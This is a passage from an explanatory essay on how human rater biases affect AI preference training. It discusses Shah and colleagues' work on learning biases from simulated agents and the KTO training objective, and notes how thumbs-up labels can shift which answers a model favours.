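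This reply is good for errors of logic and probability but weaker for preference reversals, where experiments rarely show which judgement is wrong. The method also assumes that people have true preferences hidden by bias. If people construct a preference while answering, as Slovic argues, there may be no true preference to recover.

### Learning the bias from data

An AI judge can only find biases it recognises. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a system could instead learn a person's biases by watching them. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An algorithm that allows only for random errors cannot distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who enjoys losing sleep over late papers.

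Behaviour alone is not enough to separate a person's goals from their biases, so the researchers added assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the system knows the person's goals in some of the tasks.

They tested both versions on simulated people moving around small grids in search of rewards. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, some were too confident or not confident enough, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Half of them also made random errors. A neural network learned to imitate their planning and then worked backwards from their movements to their goals. The researchers measured how much reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals:

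| How the system modelled the person | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learned the biases, with some goals known | 89.5% |
| Learned the biases, assuming near-rationality | 86.4% |
| Assumed random errors only | 79.7% |
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% |

*Averages across 12 kinds of simulated person, from Shah and colleagues.*

Learning the biases was better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network planned imprecisely. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact calculation recovered 98.1 percent of the reward, while the network that had learned from known goals recovered 86.9 percent. The researchers conclude that the loss from imprecise planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases.

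In their detailed results, learning outperformed exact calculation when the simulated people made random errors. Without such errors, the exact calculation averaged about 96 percent and the network trained on known goals about 87 percent. With them, the exact calculation fell to 48 percent, while the network reached 92 percent. Human raters also make random errors. An exact calculation designed to account for these errors might have done even better than the network, but the results do not include one.

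The assumption of near-rationality is not fully neutral, because the preference it implies depends on how errors are measured. In the worked example, joint evaluation put A ahead by 0.8 and separate evaluation put B ahead by 1.3. If a system estimates the true preference by minimising the two groups' squared errors, it puts B ahead by 0.25, halfway between the two results. If it minimises the total size of the errors instead, every value from A ahead by 0.8 to B ahead by 1.3 fits equally well, so the assumption does not determine which option is preferred.

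Biases are easier to measure when raters' goals are known. Developers could plant errors in some answers, measure how often raters who see one answer at a time miss them, and adjust the remaining ratings accordingly. If separate evaluation turned out to shift a preference by 2.1 points towards polish, adding 2.1 points to A's score would turn B's lead of 1.3 into a lead of 0.8 for A. But the adjustment would be right only for pairs with similar differences in accuracy and polish. Shah and colleagues call the assumption that biases stay the same across tasks "very strong", because people may use different shortcuts for different tasks.

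Later work in this direction, including that of Chan and colleagues, still needs such assumptions. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a 2020 method that infers a person's goals together with their mistaken beliefs about how the world works. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) returns to the question of whether behaviour can reveal a user's bias at all. It argues that standard training treats the user as an all-knowing judge, when the user may be a learner with false beliefs.

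### A training objective borrowed from psychology

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead built a model of human bias into the training objective. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, draws on prospect theory, which says that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, that each further gain or loss matters less, and that losses matter more than equal gains. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with gambles, the typical person weighted a loss 2.25 times as heavily as a gain.

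KTO needs only a label that says whether a single answer is good or bad. It trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model, to maximise the value that a person would supposedly see in its answers:

value of a good answer = G × σ(c × (r − z))

value of a bad answer = L × σ(c × (z − r))

Here r measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began, on a logarithmic scale. The reference point z is the estimated average change across the model's answers. The constant c sets how quickly the value levels off, and G and L are the weights on good and bad answers. Training therefore raises r above z for good answers and lowers it below z for bad ones.

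Despite its name, KTO does not include loss aversion by default, because G and L, its weights for good and bad answers, are both 1. When Ethayarajh and colleagues varied the weights, they usually got the best results by giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. The tested setting closest to human loss aversion counted bad answers twice as heavily, and it cut one model's score on a set of hard reasoning problems from 52.6 to 30.5 percent. The researchers suggest that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and that weighting bad answers more heavily may suit tasks such as preventing abuse.

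Other parts borrowed from prospect theory did help. Removing the reference point lowered scores on the same problems by 3.6 points, and replacing the S-shaped curve with one that never levels off for badly misjudged answers lowered them by 9.4. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. But better scores do not show that people judge text this way. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive the quality of text. Later papers often treat KTO as a practical tool. *SLIME* (2026) describes KTO's two weights as a way to handle data with far more bad examples than good ones, and *MR-Align* (2025) adapts KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

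The weighting method is designed to remove bias, on the assumption that bias hides what people want. KTO has nearly the opposite aim of satisfying people's biased perception of value, so it isn't meant to correct reversals.

KTO resolves contradictory labels by following the majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove this for two answers when good and bad labels have equal weight. If 60 percent of raters prefer A but the starting model gives B far more often, a model trained with DPO can still end up giving B more often. Each KTO update raises A's probability relative to B's, but this doesn't guarantee that A will be more likely when training ends. The researchers also warn that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

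In a preference reversal, the answer the majority prefers depends on the mix of joint and separate judgements in the data, so KTO could favour either answer in the worked example.

KTO can also change the evaluation mode. Most of the experiments used existing comparisons, and the researchers labelled every winner good and every loser bad. They call this assumption naive, since a rater who prefers A to B may think both are good. These labels came from joint evaluation, although KTO treats them as judgments of single answers. In a real service, the cheapest source of labels would be the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and users usually see only one reply at a time. A company that switched from paired comparisons to these buttons would replace joint evaluation with separate evaluation, and its model could start to favour B over A without any change in what users prefer.
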